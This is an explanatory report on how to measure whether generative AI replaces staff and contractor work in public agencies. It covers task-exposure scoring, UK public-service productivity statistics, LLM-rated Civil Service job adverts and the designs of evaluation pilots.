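# Measuring how generative AI changes staffing, skills and contractor work in government

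## What labour substitution means in a public agency and what must be measured

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot, that produces text, code, images or summaries on request. Public servants use it to write emails, edit documents and draft reports. Governments, including those of the Netherlands and New Zealand, are buying it while announcing staff cuts. Researchers are trying to establish whether it has taken over work that people used to do. They draw on labour economics, the evaluation of public programmes, and a specialised branch of official statistics that measures what public services produce.

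Labour substitution occurs when an agency needs fewer staff or contractor hours to deliver the same public service at the same quality because AI does part of the work. Augmentation occurs when AI helps people do more or better work without reducing their hours.

A fall in staff numbers after an agency adopts AI does not by itself show that AI replaced human work. Suppose a benefits office employed 1,000 people when it bought an AI assistant and employs 800 eighteen months later. The assistant may be doing the work of 200 people. Or the office may have frozen hiring, handed part of its caseload to a supplier, received fewer claims, or begun sending out letters with more mistakes.

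### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists usually start by splitting a job into its tasks. According to *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), a technology's effect on the number of jobs depends on how much work it automates, how far the productivity gains raise demand, and whether new tasks emerge.

Before the AI arrives, a caseworker in that benefits office spends 150 minutes on a claim (all times here are invented): 50 reading the file, 30 speaking to the claimant, 40 deciding, and 30 writing the decision letter. Once the software summarises the file and drafts the letter, reading takes 20 minutes and writing takes 5. The phone call still takes 30, and deciding takes 35 because the summary puts the evidence in order. The caseworker also spends 30 minutes on a new task, checking the summary against the medical evidence and the letter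 against the decision, so the claim now takes 120 minutes.

A study that timed only the letter would report a saving of 25 minutes out of 30, and one that timed all the old tasks but left out the checking would report a saving of an hour. With the checking included, the caseworker saves half an hour out of two and a half, or a fifth.

Saving time on each claim does not necessarily mean that the office needs fewer caseworkers. In a market, cheaper production can lower prices and attract enough new customers to keep all the staff busy. A benefits office does not sell its services, but it may have a backlog of claims that can use the time saved. If an office decides 60,000 claims a month and the staff time per claim falls from 2.5 hours to 2, the same staff can decide 75,000. This is augmentation, because claimants wait less and no jobs are cut.

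### From exposure to posts

Between "AI could do this" and "AI replaced someone" lies a chain of separate facts, and a claim of substitution needs all of them:

1. Exposure: what share of the job's tasks could AI technically do?
2. Use: do staff actually use it for those tasks?
3. Time saved: do the tasks take less time once checking and correction are included?
4. Time reused: what do staff do with the time they gain?
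5. Posts: does the agency employ fewer people? Headcount is the number of people; FTE (full-time equivalent) counts part-timers by the share of a full week they work.
6. Contractor work: do people on suppliers' payrolls, including consultants, outsourced service staff and temporary specialists, work more or fewer hours for the agency?
7. Output and quality: does the public still get the same service?

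Most published evidence covers only the first links. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that most of the studies they reviewed assess only technical feasibility and that few look at adoption. Measured gains in time and output shrink as the setting becomes more realistic, from 20–60% in controlled trials to 15–30% in field experiments, and are generally smaller still in natural experiments, which compare workplaces after the fact. Over 70% of the experimental studies use simple, well-defined tasks. An estimate of payroll savings based on laboratory results therefore starts from the most favourable figures available.

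Evidence from government itself has about the same limits. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. They found that 68% had used generative AI at work, and that in the UK the share had risen from 22% in 2023 to 55%. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents used it, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Of the users, 79% said it had made them more productive, but only 29% said it had raised what their employers expected of them. This gap is a rough sign that few managers were turning the time saved into anything measurable. It is rough because the productivity figure is the users' own impression, and because the researchers recruited through Prolific, a paid online panel whose members may be keener on technology than their colleagues, and did not weight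 the answers to match the workforce. Agency pilots such as the UK government's Copilot trials also concentrate on use and minutes saved.

Some studies link AI exposure directly to staffing without measuring the steps in between. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, combined fixed exposure scores for occupations with US federal employment records from 2019 to 2024. In agencies whose average exposure rose, the share of routine jobs fell and the share of expert jobs grew. But because the scores are fixed, an agency's average changes only when its mix of occupations changes. An agency that loses warehouse workers and hires budget analysts will show rising exposure and a falling routine share even if nobody there has used an AI tool. The period also begins more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. Pieroni and Rossello Roig write that their method cannot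 identify the effects of deploying AI.

### Counting human hours

A working formula keeps the later links in view:

human hours needed = units of service delivered × (staff hours per unit + contractor hours per unit), with quality held constant

Staff hours must include time spent checking the AI's work, and contractor hours must include time a supplier's staff spend running the AI or correcting its work for the agency.

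In the benefits office, each of the 60,000 monthly claims takes 2.5 hours of staff time, plus half an hour from a supplier's employees who scan and index the post. The table compares four ways the office could end up with a fifth fewer staff hours.

| What happened | Claims decided | Staff hours per claim | Contractor hours per claim | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60,000 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 180,000 |
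| AI does part of the work | 60,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 150,000 |
| Work moves to the supplier | 60,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 180,000 |
| Fewer people claim | 48,000 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 144,000 |
| Staff skip steps | 60,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 150,000 |

In all four cases, the office's own staff hours fall from 150,000 to 120,000 and it loses 200 posts. Total hours fall most when fewer people claim, even though each claim takes as long as before. When the work moves to the supplier, the agency's own staff list shrinks but nothing else is saved. The case where staff skip steps matches real substitution in every column, so telling them apart requires quality measures such as error rates and successful appeals.

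A drop in hours per claim at constant quality may not be caused by AI, since a shorter claim form could have saved the same time. Attributing the drop to AI requires an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what staffing and output would have been without AI. Evaluators usually base this estimate on a comparison group of similar people or offices that did not get the tool.

Ordinary staffing statistics can leave out contractor work altogether. The UK's Office for National Statistics counts agency nurses among the goods and services the NHS buys, because the NHS does not employ them, but it counts "bank" nurses, the NHS's own temporary staff, as labour. When a hospital replaces bank nurses with agency nurses, its measured labour input therefore falls even though the ward has just as many nurses.

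### Why agencies adjust staffing differently from firms

Much of what economists know about automation comes from firms and applies poorly to public agencies. A firm that needs fewer hours per unit can cut its price, expand or dismiss people. An agency has no sales price to cut, and its staffing depends on the budget its legislature approves and often on a headcount cap. It can lose posts to a cap where AI has had no effect, or keep posts in a settled budget for years after the work has gone.

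Employment protection further delays staffing reductions. Where managers cannot easily dismiss civil servants, savings tend to appear through attrition, when somebody resigns, retires or transfers and the agency does not fill the vacancy. A study that follows an office for twelve months may find no lost posts because too few people have left yet. A study can just as easily attribute lost posts to AI when it did not cause them, because people also leave for reasons unrelated to software.

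Pay is also less informative in a public agency. In the private sector, wages can move when a new tool makes a skill scarcer or more common. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, pay can rise where the technology takes over the less expert tasks and demand for specialists grows, and fall where it lets more people do expert work. On a fixed government pay scale, the salary for a grade does not change, so the adjustment has to show up in how many people the agency employs at each grade.

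Pieroni and Rossello Roig build these constraints into a model in which agency directors want to enlarge their institution and politicians weigh service delivery against electoral cost. The model predicts fewer routine jobs, more expert jobs and narrower pay differences, with more work reallocated than eliminated. The federal data fit this prediction, but for the reason already given, they would also fit an ordinary change in recruitment. Even so, an agency can substantially change who does its work while its total headcount stays flat, so total headcount is a poor first measure.

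### Output without a price

The formula requires units of service at constant quality, which are the hardest part to measure in public agencies. Statisticians can use a commercial product's price as a guide to its value, and differences in price help them adjust for quality. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) attributes the long-standing difficulty to the absence of such prices for public services.

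The traditional solution is to assume that output equals input, so that a service is worth whatever the government spends on it, after inflation. *Progress in implementing the Atkinson review recommendations* (Patterson, 2009), an article for the ONS, explains that under this method productivity growth is always zero, more spending always appears justified because it counts as more output, and a technology that lowers costs reduces measured output even if the public notices no difference. If a visa office that costs £10 million a year uses AI to decide the same number of applications for £8 million, its measured output falls by a fifth. Cutting staff also lowers measured output, while hiring people to correct the AI's mistakes raises it. According to speaking notes by Stephen Aldridge, most countries measure public-sector output this way.

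The UK has gone further than most in counting output directly. For most services, the ONS builds a cost-weighted activity index. It counts activities, such as hospital treatments or benefits in payment, and weights the growth in each by its share of spending:

output growth = sum over activities of (share of spending × growth in number)

If simple claims cost £50 and complex ones £500, ten extra complex claims add as much to output as a hundred extra simple ones. Statisticians then adjust for quality where they have the data. In health they use survival after operations, waiting times and patients' experience. For tax collection they use the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax due and the tax paid. For benefits they use the rate of fraud and error.

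Each step has a weakness that matters for AI. Cost is a poor measure of value. The UK Statistics Authority gives the example of a cheap programme to help people stop smoking, which counts for little beside the expensive cancer operations it prevents. Similarly, an AI service that helped people fill in their claims correctly the first time might add almost nothing to the index. Quality adjustments can give a service too much credit for results that also have other causes. The Productivity Institute, a UK research body, points out that exam results also depend on pupils' homes and motivation.

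Benefits administration shows how other causes can produce what looks like an AI success. In 2023 its inputs fell by 7.4%, its output rose by 2.4% and its productivity grew by 10.6%, to 18.1% above the 2019 level, according to the ONS annual estimates published in March 2026. The ONS says the fall in inputs was probably due to temporary staff leaving, and the extra activity came largely from moving people from older benefits to their replacement, Universal Credit. The way activity is counted can also hide gains from AI. For Tax Credits and Child Benefit, the ONS account of its method defines activity as the number of families receiving the money. A caseworker who decides a claim in half the time adds nothing to that number, so the gain can appear only if the agency then spends less.

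About 38% of UK public-service output is still measured by assuming that output equals input. The ONS applies this assumption fully to defence, to immigration and citizenship, and to a group of other services that includes housing and environmental protection. Immigration and citizenship includes the Passport Office and visa casework, so the official productivity figures could not show any efficiency gains from AI in either. In 2023, inputs to immigration and citizenship rose by 20.6%, mainly because of demand for asylum services, and recorded output rose by the same percentage.

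### The UK's productivity record

Total public-service productivity grew slowly during two decades of digital reform. Using experimental methods, the ONS estimated average growth of 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019. Its March 2026 estimates show growth of 0.7% a year in the decade to 2019, then a sharp fall in the pandemic and a partial recovery that left productivity in 2023 4.1% below its 2019 level.

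More recent figures look better. The August 2026 edition of the ONS's *Public service productivity, quarterly, UK* (2026) puts growth at 0.7% in 2024 and 0.9% in 2025, which leaves productivity 2.5% below 2019. Generative AI spread through government offices in the same years, but these figures are not evidence that it raised productivity. Growth of this size is close to the pre-pandemic average. The 95% confidence interval for 2025 runs from a fall of 1.3% to a rise of 3.2%, and a change in how the ONS estimates health costs had just added 0.3 percentage points to the growth rate. Quality data arrive about two years late, and until then the ONS holds its quality adjustment at the last annual level, so these estimates would not show whether AI-drafted letters had become worse in 2025.

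The other obstacle is scale, because benefits administration accounts for only 1.5% of public-service spending. If AI raised its productivity by 10%, a very large gain by historical standards, the national total would rise by about 0.15%, which is too small to detect with a confidence interval 4.5 percentage points wide. Measuring whether AI replaced work in one agency therefore requires that agency's own counts of claims, hours and errors.

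## Scoring which government tasks AI could do

An agency can estimate exposure before it has bought any software, because the method needs only a description of the work, somebody to rate it and a payroll. Exposure is therefore the cheapest link in the chain to measure, and also the one furthest from a lost post. The calculation has five steps:

1. List the tasks in each job, from a standard catalogue, job adverts or diaries of the working day.
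2. Score each task for how much of it AI could do, usually between 0 and 1.
3. Weight each task by the share of working time it takes.
4. Add up the weighted scores to get the role's exposure, then average the roles according to how many people hold them.
5. Multiply each role's exposure by its salary and its number of staff, and add up the results.

In symbols:

role exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × score)

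exposed salary = sum over roles of (FTE × salary × role exposure)

The first three steps all involve judgement, and the last two turn whatever errors they contain into a sum of money.

### From the Eloundou rubric to the public sector

Most current scoring builds on *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI. The paper uses O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations by their tasks. For each task, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a worker needs without lowering quality. A task usually scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. The best-known results, as summarised by the AI company Cohere (2026), are that 80% of US workers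 have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half.

The 50% threshold makes these averages easy to misread. A task scores 0 if AI cuts the time it takes by 40%, and a task whose time AI halves scores the same as one it removes entirely. Half the tasks in a job could be exposed even if AI saved only a quarter of the working time. The review *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) says the scores reflect what was technically feasible with early-2023 models, judged against a US list of separate tasks, and warns that people who reuse the scores often leave out these limits.

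The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, applied the approach to the whole UK public sector in *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (July 2024). The sector then had nearly 6 million employees and an annual wage bill of £240 billion. The institute estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. It then excluded the time saved by 2.3 million people in short-staffed professions such as nursing and care work, assuming they would use it to work less unpaid overtime. That left a sixth of all working time, worth £41 billion a year, or £37 billion after running costs. To make these savings, the government would have to employ about a million fewer people, with AI "used to its fullest possible extent". The estimate also includes sensors and robots, so it is not a figure for generative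 AI alone.

The news site 404 Media, in *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, then reported that GPT-4 had done the scoring. The researcher Dallas Card described the method in *Credible Estimates and Open Science*. The institute took about 20,000 O*NET tasks and had GPT-4 classify each by features that affect whether AI can do it. It then gave GPT-4 those classifications and asked it to name a suitable type of tool, estimate the time saved and judge whether the tool would be worth its cost. No human rated the tasks. The institute wrote in its method section, quoted in PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial*, that it had introduced these stages because GPT-4 "struggled with some assessments" without guidance. The linguist Emily Bender compared the exercise to shaking a Magic 8 ball.

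Card's criticism is more useful than the mockery because it also applies to human raters. The institute published too little for anyone to repeat the scoring, but a panel of experts would have had much the same difficulty judging tasks out of context. One O*NET task is to compile and analyse data for environmental reports, on subjects such as drainage and the location of structures. Software very probably does part of that already, and better AI would change the task as well as the time it takes, so an expert who scores it 0.6 is guessing how a future office will organise the work.

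The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, improved on the third step. In *Mapping the potential*, Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues (2025) started from data on how public-sector workers spend their time. According to BABL AI's *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*, they scored 91 activities in 20 categories from 0 to 1 for how far generative AI could support them, and found that it could support 41% of public-sector work. The figure was 49% for education and 33% for health. Frontline staff spent 38% of their time on work that AI could support, compared with 47% for other staff.

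Nguyen (2025) describes an ONS pilot in February 2024 in which 1,915 public-sector workers kept time-use diaries for two 24-hour periods. Diaries show how long people spend on email, which O*NET and job adverts cannot.

The Turing Institute's 41% does not confirm the Blair Institute's 40%, because the two figures measure different things. The Blair figure is the share of tasks that AI of any kind, including robots, could partly automate. The Turing figure concerns work that generative AI could support, which is a weak condition. For example, a teacher who asks for a draft lesson plan and then rewrites it has had support but may have saved no time.

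### The Civil Service, advert by advert

A generic list of activities doesn't show what a particular government employs people to do. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026, revised August 2026) takes its task list from job adverts for the UK Civil Service, which staffs central departments and agencies and excludes most teachers and nurses. The researchers collected adverts published between February 2018 and May 2026 and, after removing duplicates and unusable entries, kept 283,484 vacancies from 83 departments and agencies.

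Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted 2.7 million tasks from the adverts and scored them. Seven models from other companies then scored the same tasks. The models had to estimate, in steps of 0.1, the fraction of a task's "substantive content" that current AI systems could perform. A task that needs physical presence gets 0. Scores of 0.3 to 0.4 mean that AI can produce a first draft while a person does the core reasoning. At 0.7 to 0.8, AI produces the main output and a person reviews it. At 0.9 or above, a person only sets up the work and spot-checks it. A task's final score is the average of the eight models' scores.

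This scale avoids the 50% threshold of the Eloundou rubric, but it measures content rather than time saved. A score of 0.5 means that AI could produce half the content of a task, which would not necessarily save half the time.

Job adverts do not give the hours spent on each task, so Ledingham and colleagues assumed that recruiters list the most time-consuming tasks first, and gave each task three quarters of the weight of the one before it. In an advert with eight tasks, the first counts for 28% of the job and the last for 4%. The researchers chose this rate after talking to hiring managers and have not tested it against measured time. Results for the workforce as a whole were similar when the weights fell faster or slower, or were all equal.

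Adverts also over-represent the jobs that departments advertise most often. Policy posts make up 13.5% of vacancies but 7.2% of staff. Ledingham and colleagues corrected for this by raking, which means repeatedly adjusting each vacancy's weight until the sample matches the official FTE totals for every department, grade and profession. The reweighted sample represents 491,710 FTE, or 94% of the Civil Service.

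Average exposure was 36.3%. Multiplying each role's exposure by its salary bill gives £7.54 billion, which Ledingham and colleagues call the "technical opportunity". This is 35.8% of the total salary bill of £21.08 billion, slightly below the average exposure because better-paid roles score a little lower.

The most likely error in the task list is that it includes too little routine work. Job adverts are written to attract applicants, and Ledingham and colleagues say that in their experience Civil Service adverts tend to leave out administrative chores, which AI is more likely to be able to do. If so, 36.3% is too low for the jobs as people do them.

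### Why job titles explain so little

Exposure varies between professions, from 0.31 to 0.48, and between departments, from 0.29 to 0.45. It varies much less between grades, from 0.30 to 0.37. These averages hide most of the variation. Ledingham and colleagues split the total variance of the scores into the part that comes from differences among the tasks inside a role and the part that comes from differences between the averages of whole roles:

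total variance (0.0221) = within roles (0.0145) + between roles (0.0077)

The figures are rounded, and the within-role part is 65.3% of the total. Most jobs mix work that AI could largely do with work it could do little of. For example, a caseworker writes letters and interviews claimants, and a lawyer summarises documents and appears in court. Average scores for jobs therefore differ far less than scores for individual tasks.

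The other 34.7% of the variance is between roles, and profession and grade explain little of it. Grouping roles by profession and grade, so that all Higher Executive Officers in finance are together, gives 244 groups and explains 4.0% of the total variance. Adding department gives 7,293 groups and explains 13.4%. The remaining 61.4% of the variation between roles is among roles with the same department, profession and grade. A workforce planner could therefore learn little about which posts AI affects from a table of exposure by profession and grade.

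Using one standard task list for everyone with the same job title can change the exposure score considerably. In the 2,818 adverts for government economists, average exposure was 0.39. The same scoring method gave 0.53 for the 13 tasks that O*NET lists for economists and 0.61 for the 12 tasks in ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. The gaps were much smaller for HR managers and lawyers.

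Some of the measured variation is probably noise. Two managers can describe the same job differently, and random errors in scoring individual tasks add to the variance within roles. Ledingham and colleagues checked one possible artefact, the number of tasks in an advert, and found that it explains only about 2% of the differences in spread. Work diaries from people in the advertised posts would show how much of the remaining variation is real.

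### Four types of role

The same study classifies each role by its average exposure and by how much the scores of its tasks vary. Following research on US firms, Ledingham and colleagues reason that a high average gives AI more scope to take over work, while a wide spread of scores leaves the worker with other tasks to move into. They first separated the quarter of the workforce with the highest average exposure from the rest, then divided each group by spread.

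| Type | Average exposure | Spread among tasks | FTE | Mean score | Salary bill | Exposed salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Top quarter | Lowest quarter of this group | 30,730 | 0.484 | £1.23bn | £0.60bn |
| Augmentation | Top quarter | All others in this group | 92,197 | 0.473 | £3.34bn | £1.58bn |
| Concentrated | Lower three quarters | Highest quarter of this group | 92,053 | 0.346 | £3.59bn | £1.24bn |
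| Insulated | Lower three quarters | All others in this group | 276,730 | 0.319 | £12.91bn | £4.12bn |

The scoring rule fixes the size of the Displacement group, so its total of 30,730 FTE is not an estimate of how many Civil Service jobs AI threatens. The rule selects a quarter of a quarter of the workforce, which is 6.25% of 491,710. If AI became twice as capable and every score doubled, the group would still contain 30,730 FTE. Cutting at the top tenth instead of the top quarter would give 1% of the workforce, and cutting at the halfway point would give 25%. Ledingham and colleagues call the scheme illustrative and say that the data have no natural break at the quartile. About 81,000 FTE are so close to the boundaries that a small shift would move many of them into another type.

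The scores do help identify which roles belong in the Displacement group, though it is debatable whether an even spread of scores makes a job easier to replace. Displacement roles average 0.484, barely above the 0.473 of Augmentation roles, and differ mainly in that all their tasks score about the same. On the study's rubric, a score near 0.5 describes shared work in which a person directs the AI, adds context and checks more than a sample of the output. A role made up entirely of such tasks would need a person for every task. A role with two fully automatable tasks and two that AI does not affect might be easier to cut, since a manager could automate the first two and give the others to a colleague.

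The Insulated label misleads in the opposite direction. Insulated roles account for £4.12 billion of the £7.54 billion, more than half, because there are so many of them and AI could still do about a third of their content. "Augmentation" also describes a pattern of scores here, and does not mean that anyone in those roles has been observed doing more or better work with AI. Ledingham and colleagues then compare the scores with later recruitment and simulate redesigned jobs, and both exercises depend on how reliable the scores are.

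### Testing the instrument

A good exposure measure should give the same score when the instructions are reworded or the rater changes, and researchers have now varied both.

Before the main run, Ledingham and colleagues had one model score 5,623 tasks under eleven versions of a prompt. One version was an exact repeat, to show how much scores vary by chance, and 95% of its scores were within 0.1 of the original. Telling the model that it was an expert occupational analyst changed scores little more than the repeat did. Removing the numbers that marked each band of the scale, while keeping the descriptions, shifted the distribution of scores 27 times as far as the repeat did and lowered the average by 13%. Dropping the request to give a reason before the score shifted the distribution 12 times as far. The final prompt kept the components that mattered, but it also replaced the first version's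 question about time saved with the question about content, which the test did not cover.

Exposure scores can depend heavily on which AI model rates the tasks. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models score the same tasks with the Eloundou rubric. The highest mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models fell as low as 57%. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study from Yin's university, Northwestern, puts the range at 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. One model classed 3% of occupations as high-risk and another 51%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

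*Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin for IZA World of Labor, gives the 14% and 51% as the share of occupations with high exposure. The 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure fits the other version, in which the figures are about tasks.

Differences this large affect conclusions about jobs. Yin and colleagues used scores from different models in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time in more and less exposed groups. The estimated county-level effect of exposure was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, but positive and not significant with another's. The result of a staffing study that uses one model's ratings could therefore depend on which model was chosen.

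Models disagree less in later evidence. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compared three newer models on 17,951 pairs of occupations and tasks, using a rubric that first screens out tasks requiring physical work. The three models gave the average occupation scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. Ledingham and colleagues' eight models disagreed more than these three but less than the models in the earlier evidence, with averages from 0.274 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.438 for two others, a ratio of 1.6. A tight rubric seems to remove much of the disagreement, though the choice of models may also explain part of the difference. Scaling the £7.54 billion by the eight models' averages gives a rough idea of how much the remaining disagreement matters. The total would be about £5.3 billion if Sonnet had done all the scoring, and £8.4 billion if either of the two models with the highest averages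 had.

The eight models ranked the tasks more similarly than they scored them. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. The tasks on which their scores differed most were mainly junior and clerical. For photocopying and scanning documents, three models gave 0 because a person has to operate the machine, while one gave 1.0, reasoning that existing technology, "not necessarily AI", can automate the work. The average was 0.44, but no model gave a score close to that. For tasks like this, the average hides a disagreement about whether physical handling counts.

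Human raters disagreed about which tasks AI could do. Fifteen specialists in AI tools for the Civil Service scored 71 tasks from ten roles with the same rubric. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.361, against 0.673 for the eight models on the full set of tasks. But the models' average scores correlated closely with the humans' average scores (0.894), because averaging cancels out differences between individual raters. Ledingham and colleagues also split the reviewers at random 500 times into groups of eight and seven. The models' average matched the group of seven almost as well as the other eight reviewers did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.89.

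The models can stand in for a panel of this kind and are probably a better guide than any one specialist, whose scores correlated on average only 0.664 with the panel's. The test cannot show that the panel was right. All fifteen reviewers develop or evaluate AI tools and may share the same hopes for them, and nobody in either group tried the tasks with AI and recorded the results.

Comparisons with actual use come a little closer to such a test. Ledingham and colleagues measured how similar each task's wording was to a list of tasks for which people commonly use Claude. This similarity had a positive but weak correlation with exposure, at 0.284 for tasks and 0.386 for whole vacancies. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), which compares AI raters for an index of UK jobs, tested whether the index distinguished workers who reported using AI software from those who did not. With two of the raters,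 a randomly chosen user scored higher than a randomly chosen non-user about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Exposure is related to use, but many highly exposed workers do not use AI.

Usage records cannot simply replace the ratings, because different AI services have different customers. *Who Uses AI?* (2026), by Yin and Burhan Ogut, built exposure measures from different platforms' usage records. According to Northwestern University, the choice of platform shifted later estimates of employment effects by 42% to 93%.

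### Scores go out of date

Ledingham and colleagues also had older versions of two of their models rescore the tasks from 10,000 vacancies. The older versions gave lower scores. Average exposure across the workforce was 0.32 with Meta's Llama 3 and 0.41 with its successor, and 0.30 with the older version of Amazon's Nova and 0.40 with the newer one. The older versions also ranked roles differently. The correlation between old and new scores was 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Nova, lower than the 0.68 between two current models from different companies.

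A natural explanation is that AI improved and the newer models took account of it. The older versions may also be worse judges, and the change in ranking suggests that this is at least part of the explanation. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), 2026 models that had to base their scores on retrieved evidence and descriptions of working conditions classed far more tasks as not exposed than GPT-4 had in 2023. The paper attributes this to more careful scoring, not weaker AI.

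An agency that scores its workforce in 2024 and again in 2026 therefore cannot treat the difference as growth in what AI can do. To compare the two years, it would have to rescore the 2024 task list with the 2026 raters, and even then it would learn only how the work had changed. Yin and colleagues object that the method is circular because the technology being studied also does the scoring. They recommend reporting results from several models, which at least shows the disagreement between them.

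Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, finds that two of the most cited sets of exposure scores, including Eloundou's GPT-4 ratings, largely measure how cognitive an occupation is. If that is right, comparing high-exposure and low-exposure jobs largely means comparing desk work with other work, and anything else that affects desk jobs, such as a cut to headquarters budgets, will look like an effect of AI.

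### One caseworker in pounds

The caseworker in the invented benefits office spends 150 minutes on each claim, divided among four tasks. Suppose the job advert lists deciding the claim first because it sounds like the most important duty, and a panel of models has produced the scores below. The table weights the scores once by the tasks' order in the advert, using Ledingham and colleagues' rule, and once by the minutes spent on each task.

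| Task, in advert order | Score | Weight from order | Weight from minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide the claim | 0.3 | 37% | 27% |
| Speak to the claimant | 0.1 | 27% | 20% |
| Read the case file | 0.7 | 21% | 33% |
| Write the decision letter | 0.8 | 15% | 20% |
| Role exposure | | 0.40 | 0.49 |

With the weights from order, the sum is 0.37 × 0.3 + 0.27 × 0.1 + 0.21 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.8, or 0.40 with unrounded weights. This makes about £12,900 of a £32,000 salary exposed, compared with about £15,800 using the weights from minutes. If raters scored every task 0.1 lower, as the older models did on average, the first figure would fall to about £9,700. For an office of 1,000 caseworkers, the result ranges from £9.7 million to £15.8 million, even though the claims, staff and software are the same.

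The four tasks' scores vary widely, so the role could not fall into the Displacement group. It would count as Augmentation or Concentrated, depending on whether its average score is in the top quarter. That could change with the weights chosen.

Once checking was included, AI saved this caseworker a fifth of their working time, worth £6,400 of salary. That is less than half of what the minute-weighted score implies, because the rubric covers how much of a task's content AI could produce but leaves out the time a careful person needs to check that content against the medical evidence.

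The £7.54 billion figure for the Civil Service applies the same calculation to 491,710 FTE staff. It is the salary for the share of work that AI of late 2025 and early 2026 could perform, according to the average of eight models' ratings. It does not depend on any department having used AI. It excludes the price of the software and the time spent installing it, and does not consider whether the law or old computer systems would allow AI's use.

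An exposure score also does not show how many posts a department could cut. An exposure of 0.40 for each of 1,000 caseworkers does not make 400 of them redundant, because the exposed work is spread across all 1,000 and the remaining 600 would have to take over every interview and decision. Ledingham and colleagues suggest that the estimated saving of £0.60 billion for Displacement roles may be too low, since a department that does not replace a leaver saves the whole salary, which would raise the total to as much as £1.23 billion. But by their scores, AI could do only 48% of the work in those roles. A department would save the whole salary only if it dropped the other 52% or found colleagues with time to do it.

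## Measuring time saved in agency pilots

An agency can time its staff's work with an AI tool, but it has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. Agencies have made this estimate in very different ways, and the saving they report depends heavily on the method.

### What each design protects against

In its *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, the UK Treasury advises evaluators to look first for a way to run a randomised trial. AI tools suit such trials better than most government projects do, because an IT team can give one person a licence and not the next.

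In the simplest pilot, the agency gives licences to a randomly chosen half of the staff who could use the tool and measures everyone's working time. Random choice protects against selection bias, because staff who ask for an AI licence tend to like new software or write a lot of documents, and they may have worked faster than their colleagues before the tool arrived. A lottery spreads these people evenly between the two groups, apart from chance, so the agency can attribute a later difference in working time to the tool.

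If managers are unwilling to deny anyone the tool, they can randomise when each office gets it. For example, half the offices could get it in January and the other half in July, with the second half serving as the comparison group until then. This protects against selection as well as withholding the tool would, but only until July. After that every office has the tool, so the trial cannot detect effects that take longer to appear, such as posts left empty when people retire.

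An evaluator can measure time saved by randomising encouragement, even when everyone already has access to the tool. A random half of the staff receives training or reminders, and the evaluator compares that half with the rest, whether or not individuals used the tool. Suppose 60% of the encouraged caseworkers use it and 40% of the others do, and the encouraged group takes two minutes less per claim on average. The difference must come from the extra 20% of caseworkers who used the tool because they were encouraged, so it saved them about ten minutes per claim (2 ÷ 0.2). This calculation is valid only if the training did not speed people up in some other way, for example by teaching them keyboard shortcuts.

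Without a lottery, the evaluator can match each user with a non-user of the same grade, age and type of job. Matching accounts for differences the agency has recorded, but not for unmeasured ones such as motivation. If offices get the tool at different times, the evaluator can use a difference-in-differences analysis, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between early and late offices and of any event that affects both equally, such as a Christmas backlog. The estimate will be biased if the offices' workloads were already changing at different rates, as they would be if managers gave the tool first to the offices with the fastest-growing queues.

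Difference-in-differences also requires a baseline, a record of how long the work took before the tool arrived. In a randomised trial a baseline is not essential, but it reduces the number of people the trial needs. A standard rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ saving to detect)²

If average time per claim varies between caseworkers with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, a trial needs 144 caseworkers in each group to detect a saving of ten minutes, and 576 to detect a saving of five. But if caseworkers' times before the trial have a correlation of 0.7 with their times during it, adjusting for the earlier times cuts both numbers roughly in half.

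Small teams can still run a trial by randomising days instead of people. In the Treasury's invented example, 12 grant officers assess applications for 20 working days, and each day a random half of them use the AI. That gives 120 officer-days with the tool and 120 without (the Treasury writes 60 of each, which is half the correct number). But officers may find the switching confusing and work differently from colleagues who use one method throughout.

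Colleagues also share what the tool produces. When one Copilot user circulates an automatic summary of a meeting, everyone who attended saves time, including people in the comparison group, so the measured effect shrinks. Randomising whole teams reduces the problem but requires more participants, because members of a team resemble one another.

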